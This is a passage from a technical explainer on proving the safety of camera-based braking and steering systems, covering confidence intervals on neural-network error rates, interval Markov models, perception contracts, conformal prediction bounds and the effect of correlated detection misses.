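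Neither example divides distance and speed as finely as braking requires, and the number of possible controllers grows quickly with each added check. The guarantees also hold only if the test data resemble the conditions in which the system operates. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer and used in snow. Its confusion matrix would be out of date, and a controller designed around that matrix might no longer meet its requirements.

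*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to handle such changes. The robot carries two copies of its network and controller, one of which operates the robot. When the incoming data shift too far from the original test data, the system retrains the other copy's network, measures a new confusion matrix and designs a new controller from it. The robot can then switch copies without stopping. Soon after a change, however, the new matrix may be based on few images, so its entries could be far from the true error rates.

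## How uncertainty in measured error rates carries over to collision probability

An error rate measured on a limited number of images is only an estimate, and a small error in it can make an unsafe car look safe. When the car is travelling at 25 m/s and the obstacle first comes into view at 50 m, three images arrive in time, so under latched braking and independent misses the car breaks the 5 m limit with probability m³, where m is the miss rate. Suppose an engineer approves the car if this probability is at most 0.001, which means a miss rate of at most 10%. If the network's true miss rate is 12%, the probability is 0.0017 and the car should fail. But a test on 100 images would show ten or fewer misses about a third of the time, and the engineer would then approve the car.

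Testing on more images narrows the uncertainty, but slowly. In each row of the next table, the network missed 10% of the test images. The third column gives a range of miss rates compatible with that result, and the last two columns give the resulting probabilities of breaking the limit.

| Images tested | Misses | 95% interval for the miss rate | Three images in time | Eleven images in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
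| 100 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 0.0001 to 0.005 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 0.0006 to 0.0017 | 10⁻¹² to 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 5 × 10⁻¹² to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Even a test on 10,000 images does not show whether the car with three images meets the target of 0.001. With eleven images, if the measured miss rate is off by some factor, the calculated collision probability is off by that factor to the eleventh power, so a test on 100 images leaves the probability uncertain by a factor of more than a million.

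### Clopper–Pearson intervals

The intervals in the table are Clopper–Pearson intervals. If the network misses k of n images, the upper limit m_U and the lower limit m_L are the solutions of two equations:

- probability of k or fewer misses in n images, at a miss rate of m_U = α/2
- probability of k or more misses in n images, at a miss rate of m_L = α/2

Here α is the accepted risk that the interval excludes the true miss rate, 0.05 for a 95% interval. If k is 0, the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is the highest miss rate at which a test result this good would still be plausible. If the images are independent draws from the conditions of interest, a 95% interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, for any number of images.

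The simpler interval in most textbooks, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when the measured error rate is near zero, as it is for a good detector. If a detector has no misses in ten images, this interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0% to 31%.

### A conservative model in four steps

Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) carry such intervals through to the probability of collision. They work with the detection rate instead of the miss rate.

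1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, and count the images and detections in each.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin at confidence level 1 − α/|S|, where |S| is the number of bins.
3. Fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped function, to the detections, and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin.
4. Build an interval Markov decision process (IMDP) from the widened intervals and compute the lowest and highest probability of collision it allows.

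The second step uses a stricter level because all the intervals have to be right at once. If 20 separate 95% intervals fail independently, the chance that all 20 are right is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the failures are related. With 20 bins and α = 0.05, each interval is therefore allowed a 0.0025 probability of being wrong. After 1,000 images without a miss, this stricter level less than doubles the upper limit on the miss rate, from 0.37% for a single bin to 0.67% for one of 20.

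The third step widens the interval for each bin to allow for differences in the detection rate within the bin, which more data cannot remove. A detector that finds every obstacle closer than 35 m and none farther away would have a measured rate of about 50% in a bin from 30 to 40 m. A million images would give a very narrow interval around 50%, although the true rate at every distance in the bin is either 100% or 0%. The average rate in a bin always lies between the lowest and highest rates there, so if the interval contains the average, extending it at both ends by the difference between the highest and lowest rates makes it cover the rate at every distance in the bin.

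The fourth step extends the Markov chain of the previous section. Each state of the IMDP stands for a small range of distances and speeds, so the car's next position may fall in any of several states, and the model leaves the choice open. The detection rate r may take any value in its interval. The highest probability of collision from state s is then:

V(s) = largest value of r × D(s) + (1 − r) × M(s), for r in the interval

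D(s) is the maximum collision probability among the states the car could enter after a detection, and M(s) is the same for a miss. The expression is linear in r, so its maximum is at one end of the interval, which is the lower end when a miss is more dangerous than a detection. The same calculation with minimums in place of maximums gives the lowest collision probability.

### What the theorem guarantees

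Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the model is conservative, mainly assuming that the widening in each bin is at least as large as the true change in the detection rate across that bin. The interval between the lowest and highest computed values then contains the system's collision probability with probability at least 1 − α. The engineer chooses α, so the conference version, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), says the guarantee holds "with a user-specified probability". Like the earlier Markov chains, the model also assumes that the chance of detection depends only on the present state.

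The logistic curve supports the main assumption but can't prove it, because a simple logistic curve only rises or only falls with distance. If a reflection hid the obstacle only between 33 and 34 m, the curve would miss this gap in detection, and the widening would be too small. Engineers can look for such gaps by splitting a bin and comparing the error rates in its parts, but this takes more images.

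Two probabilities are easy to confuse here. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, keep them apart by nesting one inside the other: with probability at least 1 − α over the data, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. They build an IMDP in much the same way for a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a network that estimates its position from pictures. (A third probability covers a move to new surroundings.)

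The risk β applies separately to each approach to an obstacle, while the risk α applies once, to the test data. If the test images happened to be unusually easy, the bound is wrong for every car the manufacturer builds with that network, and more driving does not average out the error. An engineer who claims a collision probability of one in a million at 95% confidence still accepts a one-in-twenty chance that the method has produced a wrong bound.

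### A test with a real detector

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator with YOLO11, a later detector in the same series as YOLOv3. They collected 181,000 labelled images from 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s and built models with several bin widths. They then ran the car with automatic braking 500 times, starting 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It crashed in 330 runs (66%, with a 95% interval from 62% to 70%).

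The interval computed by the full method contained this result at every bin width. When the researchers instead put the measured rates into the model as exact values, the prediction was wrong at every bin width. Changes in the detection rate within each bin, or similarities between successive images, are more likely causes than too little data. If the images were spread evenly over 50 one-metre bins, each bin would hold about 3,600, enough to measure the average rate to within about 3 percentage points.

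The second of these also tends to make Clopper–Pearson intervals too narrow, because they treat the images as independent. Each approach supplied about 360 images, which resemble one another and so carry less information than 360 independent images would.

The system crashes in about two of every three runs, far too often for a usable product. At that rate, 500 runs are enough to measure the collision probability accurately, but they would be too few to check a prediction of one in a million. The experiment therefore supports the method where collisions are common, and its use for very rare collisions rests on the theorem and its assumptions.

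### Choosing the width of the bins

An interval from 0 to 1 would contain every result, so a useful method also has to keep its intervals narrow. Widening the bins puts more images in each one, which reduces the sampling error, but the detection rate then varies more within each bin.

The synthetic detector described earlier, which detects about 18% of obstacles at 50 m and 62% at 30 m, can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose its detection rate follows a logistic curve through those two points, and engineers have 10,000 images spread evenly over 50 m. For the bin that begins at 30 m, at 95% confidence overall, the method gives roughly the following figures in percentage points:

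| Bin width | Images in the bin | Sampling error, each side | Widening, each side | Full width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2,000 | 3 | 25 | 55 |
| 5 m | 1,000 | 4 | 12 | 33 |
| 2 m | 400 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 m | 200 | 11 | 2 | 27 |
| 0.5 m | 100 | 17 | 1 | 36 |

The best bin width here is about 2 m. With a hundred times as many images, the sampling error would be about ten times smaller, and narrower bins would be better. Narrower bins also describe the car's motion more precisely, but they add states to the IMDP and so take more computing time.

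The intervals in this example are wide even at the best setting, and the calculation of the highest collision probability uses the worst end of every one. It therefore assumes that the test underestimated the network's error rate in every bin at once, which is very unlikely. This approach keeps the guarantee simple, but it can make the computed range much wider than the evidence requires.

A lower limit of exactly zero on the detection rate in a bin is especially damaging, because the model then allows the network to miss every image there, and those images contribute nothing to the proof of safety. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same problem for IMDPs in general. When the model is built from enough sampled runs, each transition probability is either exactly zero or lies in an interval that excludes zero. A second method, which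 relies on a limit to how fast the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next, may produce intervals with a lower limit of zero because it allows transitions that never occur in the data.

### How many images are enough

If a network misses none of n images in a bin, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its miss rate has a short formula:

m_U = 1 − (α / (2|S|))^(1/n), or roughly ln(2|S|/α) / n

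For 20 bins and 95% confidence overall, the logarithm is 6.7, which gives the error-rate limit of 0.67% after 1,000 images. Ten times as many images would lower it tenfold. How much data is needed to show that the latched car breaks the 5 m limit less than once in a million approaches depends on how many images arrive in time. The table leaves out the widening for changes within a bin.

| Images in time | Highest miss rate allowed | Images without a miss needed in each bin |
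|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 6.7 million |
| 3 | 1% | 666 |
| 11 | 28% | 20 |

Engineers could also ignore the network and test the whole car. If the probability of a crash in each run is p, the probability of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude values of p above one in a million with 95% confidence, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05 when p is one in a million, which requires about three million crash-free runs. At 4 seconds each, that is almost 140 days of continuous driving. A single crash would raise the required number of runs to about 4.7 million.

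The last row of the table needs only 400 images, 20 in each of 20 bins. The arithmetic is right, but the number is so small because the calculation multiplies eleven miss rates as if the misses were independent. The three million runs don't need this assumption, since each run includes whatever makes one miss follow another.

Railway engineers have tried to make the multiplication safer by applying it to separate sensors. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) study obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. They use statistical tests to find an upper limit on a network's error probability. They divide the possible images into classes according to the network's internal structure, so that the tests exercise all of it. Their proposed system has three units with two channels each. It accepts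 a result only if all three units agree, and otherwise falls back to a safe state.

If 1,000 images without an error limited the miss rate of each of three units to 0.67%, and their errors were independent, the probability that all three would miss the same obstacle would be at most 3 in 10 million. Peleska and colleagues calculated that their design could keep the rate of hazardous failures below 10⁻⁷ per hour using cameras alone, for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They designed the channels to be statistically independent. Independence is more plausible for separate units than for successive pictures from one camera, but fog can still affect all three cameras at once.

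### Intervals for a taxiing aircraft

In their study of Boeing's taxiing system, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a different method to turn error counts into an interval for the probability of failure. They counted the network's errors on 11,108 labelled images. They defined failure as the aircraft straying more than 8 m from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. A tool called FACT derived an algebraic formula for the probability of failure, with the network's error rates as unknowns. It then found the formula's lowest and highest values over confidence intervals for those rates.

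The formula keeps each unknown rate the same throughout a run, whereas an IMDP lets it change each time the system returns to a state. FACT can therefore give narrower intervals, but the formula grows very quickly. The researchers could not compute intervals for more than four steps within two hours, although PRISM computed single probabilities for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. Over four steps, the intervals for both kinds of failure stayed within a few per cent.

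To get that far, they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the test. For example, the network never confused a heading in class 1 with one in class 2 in 2,101 images, but judging from those images alone, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. In the one case where Păsăreanu and colleagues could run FACT both with and without the unobserved errors, the intervals hardly differed. But leaving out an error because it hasn't happened yet is the same mistake as reporting a miss rate of zero after ten good images, and it could matter more in a system where the omitted error is the dangerous one.

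### Rejecting doubtful images

The same study tested a run-time guard that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. A separate program analyzed the network's internal values on 5,554 images and learned rules that pick out bad estimates. One rule, made of eight inequalities, applied to 755 images, and the network's estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees on all of them. If an image meets a selected rule, the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it hands control to the pilot.

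The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82%. On these, the share of correct position classes rose from 62% to 66%, and the share of correct heading classes from 70% to 76%. The effect on safety was larger. The error rates and motion rules that Păsăreanu and colleagues published imply the following probabilities over the four-step horizon:

| Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
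| More than 8 m from the centreline | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turned more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% |

A modest gain in accuracy thus more than halved the risk, because a failure in this model usually takes several wrong estimates in succession.

A braking car would benefit less from rejecting an image and taking another. In the taxiing model, the aircraft stays where it is while the camera takes another image, but a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m closer to the obstacle with each rejection. The model also treats repeated checks as independent, which makes the probability of ten rejections in a row about 3 in 100 million, but a dirty lens could cause all ten.

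Another limit of FACT appeared when it computed intervals for the probability of handing over to the pilot, which was around one in a million. Some of the intervals failed to widen as the confidence level rose. The researchers suspect that FACT's optimisation software could not handle such small values. A useful braking system would have collision probabilities at least this small.

### Separate tables for light and dark

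Păsăreanu and colleagues call their result an "average-case" analysis, since the confusion matrices mix every condition in the data. A confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it shows only how accurately engineers have measured the average.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* reports that a network estimated an aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright taxiing images but only 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network labelled 499 dark images correctly and 621 as turned to one side. That group has more than a thousand images, so the sampling error is only about 3 percentage points.

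The researchers calculated the risk over two stretches of 20 steps, using a separate Markov chain for each kind of light. The aircraft starts on the centreline and pointing straight ahead with probability at least 90%, and otherwise in the worst possible state.

| First stretch | Second stretch | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3% |
| bright | dark | 32% |
| dark | bright | 37% |
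| dark | dark | 55% |
| mixed data | mixed data | 31% |

The model built from mixed data overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and greatly understates it in the dark. It behaves as if the light changed at random from one image to the next.

To combine stretches, the researchers summarise each one in a matrix A and a list b. A gives the probability of moving from each safe state at the start to each safe state at the end, and b gives the probability of failure from each starting state. Two stretches in sequence have the summary:

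A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second formula adds the probability of failing in the first stretch to the probability of surviving it and then failing in the second. Computing the summaries for bright and dark stretches took 80 seconds in total, and engineers can then combine them in any order with almost no further computation.

If nobody knows the order in advance, a further rule gives a bound. Suppose that from any starting distribution that meets some condition, every type of stretch fails with probability at most ε, and that the runs that survive meet the condition again at the end. Then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most:

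1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright stretches only, the researchers found a condition that works with ε = 0.01, which bounds the risk over ten stretches at 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, they needed ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after only five stretches. This bound is still valid, but it mainly shows that the aircraft should not use this system in the dark.

The same method distinguished safer from riskier conditions for a simulated model racing car that senses the track with lidar. From a good starting position, the car's worst-case probability of failure was 7% over four right-hand bends, 34% over four left-hand bends and zero over four straights. An engineer could allow the car on a clockwise track and improve its left turns before trying it on an anticlockwise one. The researchers warn that both models are highly simplified, so the trends are more reliable than the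 exact probabilities.

They also use the measured error rates as exact values. Adding Clopper–Pearson intervals would require enough images for every state in every condition, and the union bound would have to cover every interval. With 20 distance bins and ten weather and light conditions, a braking system would have 200 intervals. The logarithm in the formula for error-free tests would rise only from 6.7 to 9.0, so each bin would need about a third more images for the same limit. But there would be ten times as many bins to fill, and the rarest conditions, such as a pedestrian in fog at night, are the hardest to photograph.

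## The case for proving the controller safe under a stated limit on perception error

A collision probability computed from error rates applies to one network, one controller and one set of test conditions. If a supplier retrains the network, engineers have to measure the rates again and repeat the calculation. Some researchers therefore first prove that the car is safe as long as perception errors stay within a stated limit, and then check whether a particular network's errors stay within it. The proof involves no images, so the size of the perception network doesn't matter, and the proof stays valid for any later network whose errors stay within the same limit.

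The limit on perception error can be generous. The roboticist Luca Carlone says in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* that perception can be imperfect as long as it doesn't put safety at risk.

### Conformance and correctness

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, call such a limit a perception contract. For every state x, a contract M gives the set M(x) of outputs that the network may produce there. The definition also uses an invariant set R, a set of safe states that the car never leaves if the controller receives correct information. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state two conditions:

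- **Conformance:** in every state x in R, and in all the weather and light the contract covers, the network's output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every state x in R and every output z in M(x), the next state f(x, c(z)) is also in R.

If both conditions hold and the car starts in R, it is still in R after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. It therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

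Correctness concerns only the equations of motion and the controller, so engineers can prove it with existing tools. Conformance depends on images, which have no formal specification, so Astorga and colleagues argue that engineers can only test it. Separating the two confines the uncertainty about the camera to one precise statement about the network.

### How many misses the car can afford

For a detector that answers only yes or no, and a car with latched braking, the contract follows from a short calculation. Suppose the car is at distance d and speed v, has not yet detected the obstacle, and can brake at a. Its slack is the distance it would have to spare if it braked at once:

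slack = d − 5 − v²/(2a)

Each missed image uses up vτ metres of slack, where τ is the time between images. Once the car brakes, the slack stays constant, because the distance to the obstacle and the remaining stopping distance shrink at the same rate. The car keeps its 5 m as long as the slack never becomes negative, so the number of further images the network may miss is:

n = (d − 5 − v²/(2a)) / (vτ), rounded down

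In the running example this is (50 − 5 − 25) / 2 = 10. The next table applies the formula to other cases, all starting 50 m from the obstacle with ten images a second.

| Speed and braking | Slack | Slack lost per miss | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 8 m/s² | 30.9 m | 1.5 m | 20 |
| 20 m/s, 8 m/s² | 20 m | 2 m | 10 |
| 20 m/s, 5 m/s² (wet road) | 5 m | 2 m | 2 |
| 25 m/s, 8 m/s² | 5.9 m | 2.5 m | 2 |
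| 27 m/s, 8 m/s² | −0.6 m | 2.7 m | too late even without a miss |

A faster camera would raise the number of misses allowed but not the total time they can take. At 30 images a second, the car in the running example could tolerate 30 misses, which still take one second.

Stated as a perception contract, the rule allows the network to output anything while the slack is at least vτ, but requires it to report the obstacle if the slack is smaller and the car is not yet braking. At 20 m/s, this restricts only images taken between 30 and 32 m from the obstacle. The contract allows any number of false alarms, because stopping unnecessarily does not bring the car too close to the obstacle.

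A network that estimates distance needs a different kind of contract. Suppose the controller starts latched braking when the estimate falls to 35 m or less. At 20 m/s, the car takes its last useful image less than 32 m from the obstacle, so it brakes in time if the network overestimates that distance by no more than 3 m. An overestimate of 10 m would be harmless at 48 m but could cause a collision at 31 m. The tolerable error therefore depends on the state.

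### Building contracts from data

Steering depends on more quantities than braking in a straight line, and the tolerable errors are hard to work out by hand. In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, showed how to compute them. They studied a simulated electric vehicle that stays in its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in camera images. From its output, the vehicle estimates its distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. The method has four steps:

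1. Divide the vehicle's possible positions and headings into cells.
2. In each cell, fit a linear formula, Az* + b, that predicts the estimate from the true values z*. This captures any regular bias.
3. Find the largest radius r such that no estimate within r of Az* + b makes the controller break the invariant in the next step.
4. Run the network on new images from the cell and count how many estimates fall within that radius.

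Each error set takes its centre from the data and its size from the safety requirement, so the resulting contract is safe by construction. The fourth step measures how well the real network conforms to that contract. The researchers also checked the contract against the controller's C code with CBMC, a program that searches software for violations. Computing the error sets took 5 to 23 minutes with 40 to 160 cells.

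In some cells, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell inside the set, but almost none did around the centre of the lane, where the vehicle is safest. The invariant required that the vehicle's deviation from its ideal path never increase. A vehicle exactly in the centre has no deviation, so almost any error in the estimate makes the controller steer it slightly away, which breaks the invariant.

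Astorga and colleagues start from the network's actual errors instead. They collect pairs of true and estimated values and search for a logical formula that allows all of them and still preserves the invariant. A learning program generates a formula as a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests on sums of the true and estimated values. A verification program then looks for a case where an error the formula allows would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program uses it to generate a better formula. The researchers doubt that people could write such formulas unaided, since few could predict how a network errs in each region.

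A contract also makes test drives more informative. A car with a poor estimate may stay in its lane because it is driving slowly on a dry road. The contract has to preserve the invariant at every speed and on every surface in the model, so checking the estimate against the contract can reveal an error that would have mattered in other conditions.

### Error bounds from conformal prediction

Engineers can also measure how large a network's errors usually are and then test whether the controller can tolerate them. Conformal prediction gives a bound on these errors without assuming any particular distribution. Engineers record N drives, note the largest error in each, and sort these N values from smallest to largest. The bound is the value in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted probability that the largest error in a new drive exceeds the bound. With 99 drives and α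 = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest value.

If the new drive comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The probability that it is no larger than the 95th value is therefore at least 95%. This bound holds however the errors within a drive depend on each other, because each drive contributes only one number. The 95% is an average over the sets of drives the engineers could have recorded.

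The same method works for the yes/no detector. Engineers could record 999 approaches at 20 m/s and count how many images the network misses before its first detection in each. If the largest count is six, a new approach has at most six misses before the first detection with probability at least 99.9%. The contract allows ten, so the car keeps its distance with at least that probability.

A single bound for a whole drive can be much too loose if the network errs mainly in a few places. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into regions and computes a bound for each. The bound for region i may fail with probability αᵢ. The method again uses the union bound, limiting the sum of these probabilities to 5%. A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries and the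 values of αᵢ. Reachability analysis then covers every state the vehicle could reach if errors stay within the bounds.

They tested the method on the simulated hill-climbing car described earlier, using blurred images, and on a model of a small racing car that takes a corner using lidar. In each case they recorded 4,000 drives and kept half for testing. The comparison method sets a separate bound for each time step instead of for each region. For each method, the table gives the result with the smallest computed sets.

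| | Bounds by region | Bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| **Hill-climbing car** | | |
| Total width of the computed sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Test drives within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| **Racing car** | | |
| Total area of the computed sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Closest possible approach to a wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test drives within the bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
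| Verification time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For the hill-climbing car, the sets became 21% smaller, but this took seven regions and five times the computing time. With two regions, the sets were much larger than the comparison method's. For the racing car, the sets shrank by only half a per cent, although the bounds also covered more of the test drives.

Two limitations matter for braking. First, the position (N + 1)(1 − α) exists in the list only if N is at least 1/α − 1, so a bound that fails in at most one drive in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded drives. This is about as demanding as testing the whole car. Second, Geng and colleagues record their drives with the same controller that they verify. A new controller would take the car through different states and require new recordings, so the network and controller are not fully separated. The detector example avoids the second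 problem, because a car that holds its speed until the first detection takes the same images up to that point whatever braking rule it uses afterwards.

### Correcting the output while driving

A contract gives the outputs that are possible in a known state, but the controller in a moving car receives only the network's output and has to estimate the state from it. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used learning to map the output to a set that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on a pad, while one that used the network's estimate directly did not.

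Miao and colleagues apply the idea to a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. For each output y, their system finds the states consistent with it, M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}, and passes the riskiest of them to the controller. In the braking example, if an estimate of 35 m may be off by up to 3 m, the obstacle could be anywhere from 32 to 38 m away, so the controller would act as if it were 32 m away.

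The corrected system is provably safe under two conditions. The network must conform to the contract, and an action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in every less risky one. Braking fits the second condition well, since braking that is early enough to avoid an obstacle at 32 m is also early enough to avoid one at 38 m. Steering fits it less well, because a car at the left edge of its lane and one at the right edge are equally close to leaving the lane but must steer in opposite directions.

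The researchers tried 54 combinations of three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with the real networks it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it either hit the car in front or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73%) and increased the average time to complete them by only 2.8%.

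The researchers had learned the sets M⁻¹(y) from about 5,000 examples, and on test data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. They traced all 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the set. The controller also made a large difference:

| Steering method | Unsafe before correction | Safe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
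| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

All three controllers used the same perception networks on the same roads in the same weather. So an engineer who cannot improve a network may still be able to make the car safer by choosing a controller that tolerates the network's errors better.

### Proofs that cover unlimited time

The correctness half of the argument can be very general. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine software with continuous motion. Its programs can contain assignments, tests, free choices, loops and differential equations, and the formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of program α. A typical safety theorem has this form:

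safe start → [(control; motion)*] no collision

The star means the car may repeat the cycle of control and motion any number of times. To prove the theorem, engineers find an invariant that is true at the start and show that each cycle preserves it. The proof then holds for a drive of any length, whereas the reachability results cover only a few seconds. The parameters can be left as symbols, so one proof covers every speed limit, reaction time and braking power within the stated constraints.

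Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved such a theorem for a car on a single straight lane with another car ahead or behind. KeYmaera X is the program that checks the proof. Let v be the speed of the rear car and w that of the car ahead. The rear car can always brake at b or harder, the car ahead brakes at no more than B, and the rear car's controller runs at least every T seconds. If the rear car holds its speed until the controller next runs, the gap has to satisfy:

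gap > L + vT + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

L is the minimum separation, which the model sets to a car's length. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s², T = 0.1 s and L = 5 m, the gap must be more than about 42 m. If the car ahead is stationary, w is 0 and the condition becomes slack > vT. This is the same condition as in the braking contract, and it means that the car can safely wait for one more image.

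The theorem defines a control envelope, the set of all actions that keep the car safe, and a neural network can choose any action in it. In 2024, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer showed in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* how to prove that a network always stays inside the envelope. Because the theorem already covers the car's motion, their software only has to check the network's choice once for each state in the invariant, without following the motion step by step.

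For networks that control a car's distance from the one in front, the check took between 47 and 300 seconds. The researchers also checked networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft in level flight. There are eight of these, one for each previous piece of advice. Two were safe, and the other six could give advice leading to an avoidable near-collision. For each of the six, the software listed every unsafe region of inputs, which numbered between 5,259 and 49,428.

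The highway study shows how much ordinary testing can miss. Prebet and colleagues trained a network to brake, coast or accelerate, and found 14,917 regions in which it chose an unsafe action. When the car in front braked hard, the network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 simulated runs, all of which started from states where a crash was avoidable. With a monitor that replaced unsafe actions with braking, it never crashed. They then trained a second network on runs with more emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car in front braked hard. Forty of these happened even with full braking, because the simulator calculated motion in steps that were too coarse.

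These networks all receive positions and speeds as exact numbers, not images, and the highway theorem assumes that the car observes its surroundings at least every T seconds. A perception contract could partly justify this assumption. If a network processes ten images a second and never misses the car ahead more than twice in a row, the controller gets an observation at least every 0.3 seconds, and the theorem applies with T = 0.3. But the controller would have to keep its last command during a miss instead of treating the road as empty. The theorem also assumes that the controller knows about the car ahead from the start, so the first detection needs a separate contract, such as the one based on slack. Errors in the measured positions and speeds would also require extra distance.

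### If no network keeps to the contract

A proof of correctness has little practical use if every real network breaks the contract, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. LaneNet almost never conformed near the centre of the lane, and Miao and colleagues' sets missed the true state in about one test case in eleven. For braking, a single pedestrian whom the network misses in all eleven images breaks the contract. Widening the contract to permit such a miss would make the network conform, but the car would no longer be safe under it.

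Sometimes the invariant is stricter than safety requires. Astorga and colleagues had the same difficulty with a rule that the vehicle must always move towards the centre of its lane. They relaxed it to apply only when the vehicle was far enough from the centre, and then found contracts that the network's recorded errors satisfied. The relaxed rule still kept the vehicle in its lane. This remedy doesn't help with the eleven misses, because the braking contract is no stricter than safety requires.

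Engineers can also limit the conditions in which the system operates. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, use contracts to find the range of conditions, such as lighting, in which a vision-based landing system remains stable. Engineers can also change the car, for example by lowering its speed or adding the 30 m radar described earlier. These measures make the system less useful or more expensive, but engineers can use the formula for slack to calculate the benefit.

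The remaining option is to accept that the network will sometimes break the contract and to measure how often. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) starts from the premise that real networks are unlikely to conform perfectly, and uses a result called Hoeffding's inequality to decide how many images to test. Hsieh and colleagues use the same inequality. If a share p̂ of N independent test images conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least:

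p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

Hsieh and colleagues use 300 images per cell and δ = 0.1, which gives a margin of 0.062. Even if all 300 images conform, the formula guarantees a conformance rate of only 93.8%. A Clopper–Pearson limit would give 99.2% from the same data, so part of the weakness comes from the choice of formula. They also warn against treating the result as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because their test images may not be distributed like those on a real road.

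A conformance rate per image also has to be converted into a rate per approach. The car can break the 5 m limit only if the network breaks the contract at some point during the approach, so the first event is at most as likely as the second. In the running example, suppose the network misses 10% of obstacles between 30 and 32 m. Eleven misses in a row cannot be more likely than a miss in the last of the eleven images, so the car breaks the limit in at most 10% of approaches. This bound holds however the misses are related, but it is ten billion times higher than the 10⁻¹¹ calculated earlier for independent misses.

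## Whether errors in successive images are independent

The gap between 10% and 10⁻¹¹ depends on whether misses come singly or in long runs. In the running example with latched braking, the car breaks the 5 m limit if the network misses the obstacle in all eleven images from 50 m to 30 m. Networks that each miss 10% of images can differ enormously in how often this happens:

| How the misses occur | Calculation | Probability of breaking the limit |
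|---|---|---|
| Each miss is independent of the others | 0.1¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| After a miss, the network misses the next image with probability 0.95 | 0.1 × 0.95¹⁰ | 0.06 |
| One cause blinds the network throughout 10% of approaches | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three networks have the same confusion matrix, because the matrix counts images without recording their order. The miss rate alone gives only the 10% upper bound derived earlier.

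### How much persistence it takes

Let r be the probability that the network misses the obstacle in an image after missing it in the previous one. A run of misses then lasts 1/(1 − r) images on average, and the probability of missing the obstacle in all eleven images is 0.1 × r¹⁰, where 0.1 is the probability of missing it in the first. A car at 25 m/s has only three images in which to detect the obstacle, so the probability of missing it in all three is 0.1 × r².

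| r | Average run of misses | Eleven images (20 m/s) | Three images (25 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.11 s | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 s | 10⁻⁴ | 0.025 |
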